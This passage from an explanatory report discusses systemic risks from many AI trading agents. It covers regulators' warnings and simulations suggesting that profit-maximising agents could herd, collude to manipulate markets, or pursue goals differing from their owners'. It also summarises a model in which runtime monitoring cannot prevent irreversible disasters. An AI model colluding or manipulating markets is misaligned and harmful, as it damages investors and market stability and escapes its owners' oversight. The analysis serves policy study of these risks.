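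The Bank is also testing populations of agents directly in Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to find out which features of their design lead to herding. The rules for trading firms don't include a system-level test like this. The results will depend on the simulated buyers, as in earlier simulations.

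Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in February 2025 that the speed and wide use of generative AI could lead to herding and magnify market swings. He added that agents told to maximise profit might converge on manipulating the market together. Simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji support the possibility of such collusion, though the simulated market was very simple.

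*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), by Jonathan Hall, until recently an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, discusses trading programs based on deep learning, in which a network learns its own rules from data. *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024) summarises his two concerns, that such models are complex and unpredictable, and that a program told only to maximise profit might learn to collude or to destabilise the market. In October 2025 he thought that no systemic risk from AI was yet visible, but *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned again that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

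These statements are consistent, because the warnings are about what agents might do once they have authority, and the October 2025 view was about a time when they had hardly any. The lack of visible trouble in 2025 was therefore weak evidence about the future. Hall did not ask for new regulation in 2026. According to The Legal 500, he argued that neither delegation nor the risk of an agent's goals differing from its owner's was new, and he stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules.

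That view fits one agent and its owner well, but the crash of 2010 less well. The fund's program did what the fund had told it to do, and the harm came from its sales combining with everybody else's behaviour. Better supervision by each owner would not have revealed this combined effect.

The FCA's plans have a similar gap. According to the Legal 500, the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports would begin to supply the missing records of near misses, but each firm would presumably report only cases in which its own agent nearly failed. If 50 firms' agents all worked correctly but together almost emptied an order book, the near miss might go unreported.

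### Where the comparison with markets is weakest

Trouble spreads unusually easily in markets because millions of traders watch the same price and each trade can change it. Most AI agents' work is not connected in this way. An agent that answers customers' emails or writes code for one company has little effect on the agents at another, and its errors mostly affect only that company. For such work, it may be enough to test each agent separately and account for any supplier the agents share. The trading record gives no reason to think that large populations of agents are dangerous in themselves.

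The pattern also occurs outside markets. In October 1986 data traffic between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. When a message failed to arrive, the computer that had sent it sent it again, as its rules required, and the repeats added to the congestion that had caused the loss. Van Jacobson, an engineer at one of the sites, helped to fix this with a rule that makes each computer send more slowly when messages go missing. Nearly every computer on the internet later came to use such a rule.

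The internet is an encouraging case because it became stable without a central authority or kill switch. It also weakens the argument for variety, because its computers all responded alike, by slowing down. An execution algorithm that slows down when its own sales move the price follows the same principle, and AI agents could too. But a computer loses little by slowing down, while a trader who waits in a falling market may lose a lot of money, so traders would have less reason to adopt the rule voluntarily.

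Agents may also be better than older programs at recognising nonsense. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can assess whether a large company's shares are really worth one cent, and one that answers correctly might buy when simpler programs shut down. The herding experiments by Hansen and Lee offer some support for this, since the models relied on their own information more than people did. Wang and Saxena's result with a false report is some evidence against it. So far, both results come from simulations or stylised experiments.

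The most important difference may be that market damage is easier to reverse. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, and in 2010 prices recovered within minutes. A failed bank rarely reopens, and nobody can recall data that intruders have copied. A quick recovery in share prices is therefore no guide to the damage a population of agents would do if it caused this kind of harm even once.

Nagaraj and Lee make this point mathematically. In their model, monitoring or intervening while agents are running doesn't change the probability of an irreversible disaster. Only steps that companies take beforehand change it, such as removing a dangerous ability or depending less on a single model. This result follows largely from their assumption that no review can catch the irreversible action in time. That assumption is plausible for a fast cyberattack that nobody is looking for, but less plausible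 for bank deposits, because a bank can hold a large transfer for a few hours and check how many other customers' agents have requested the same thing.
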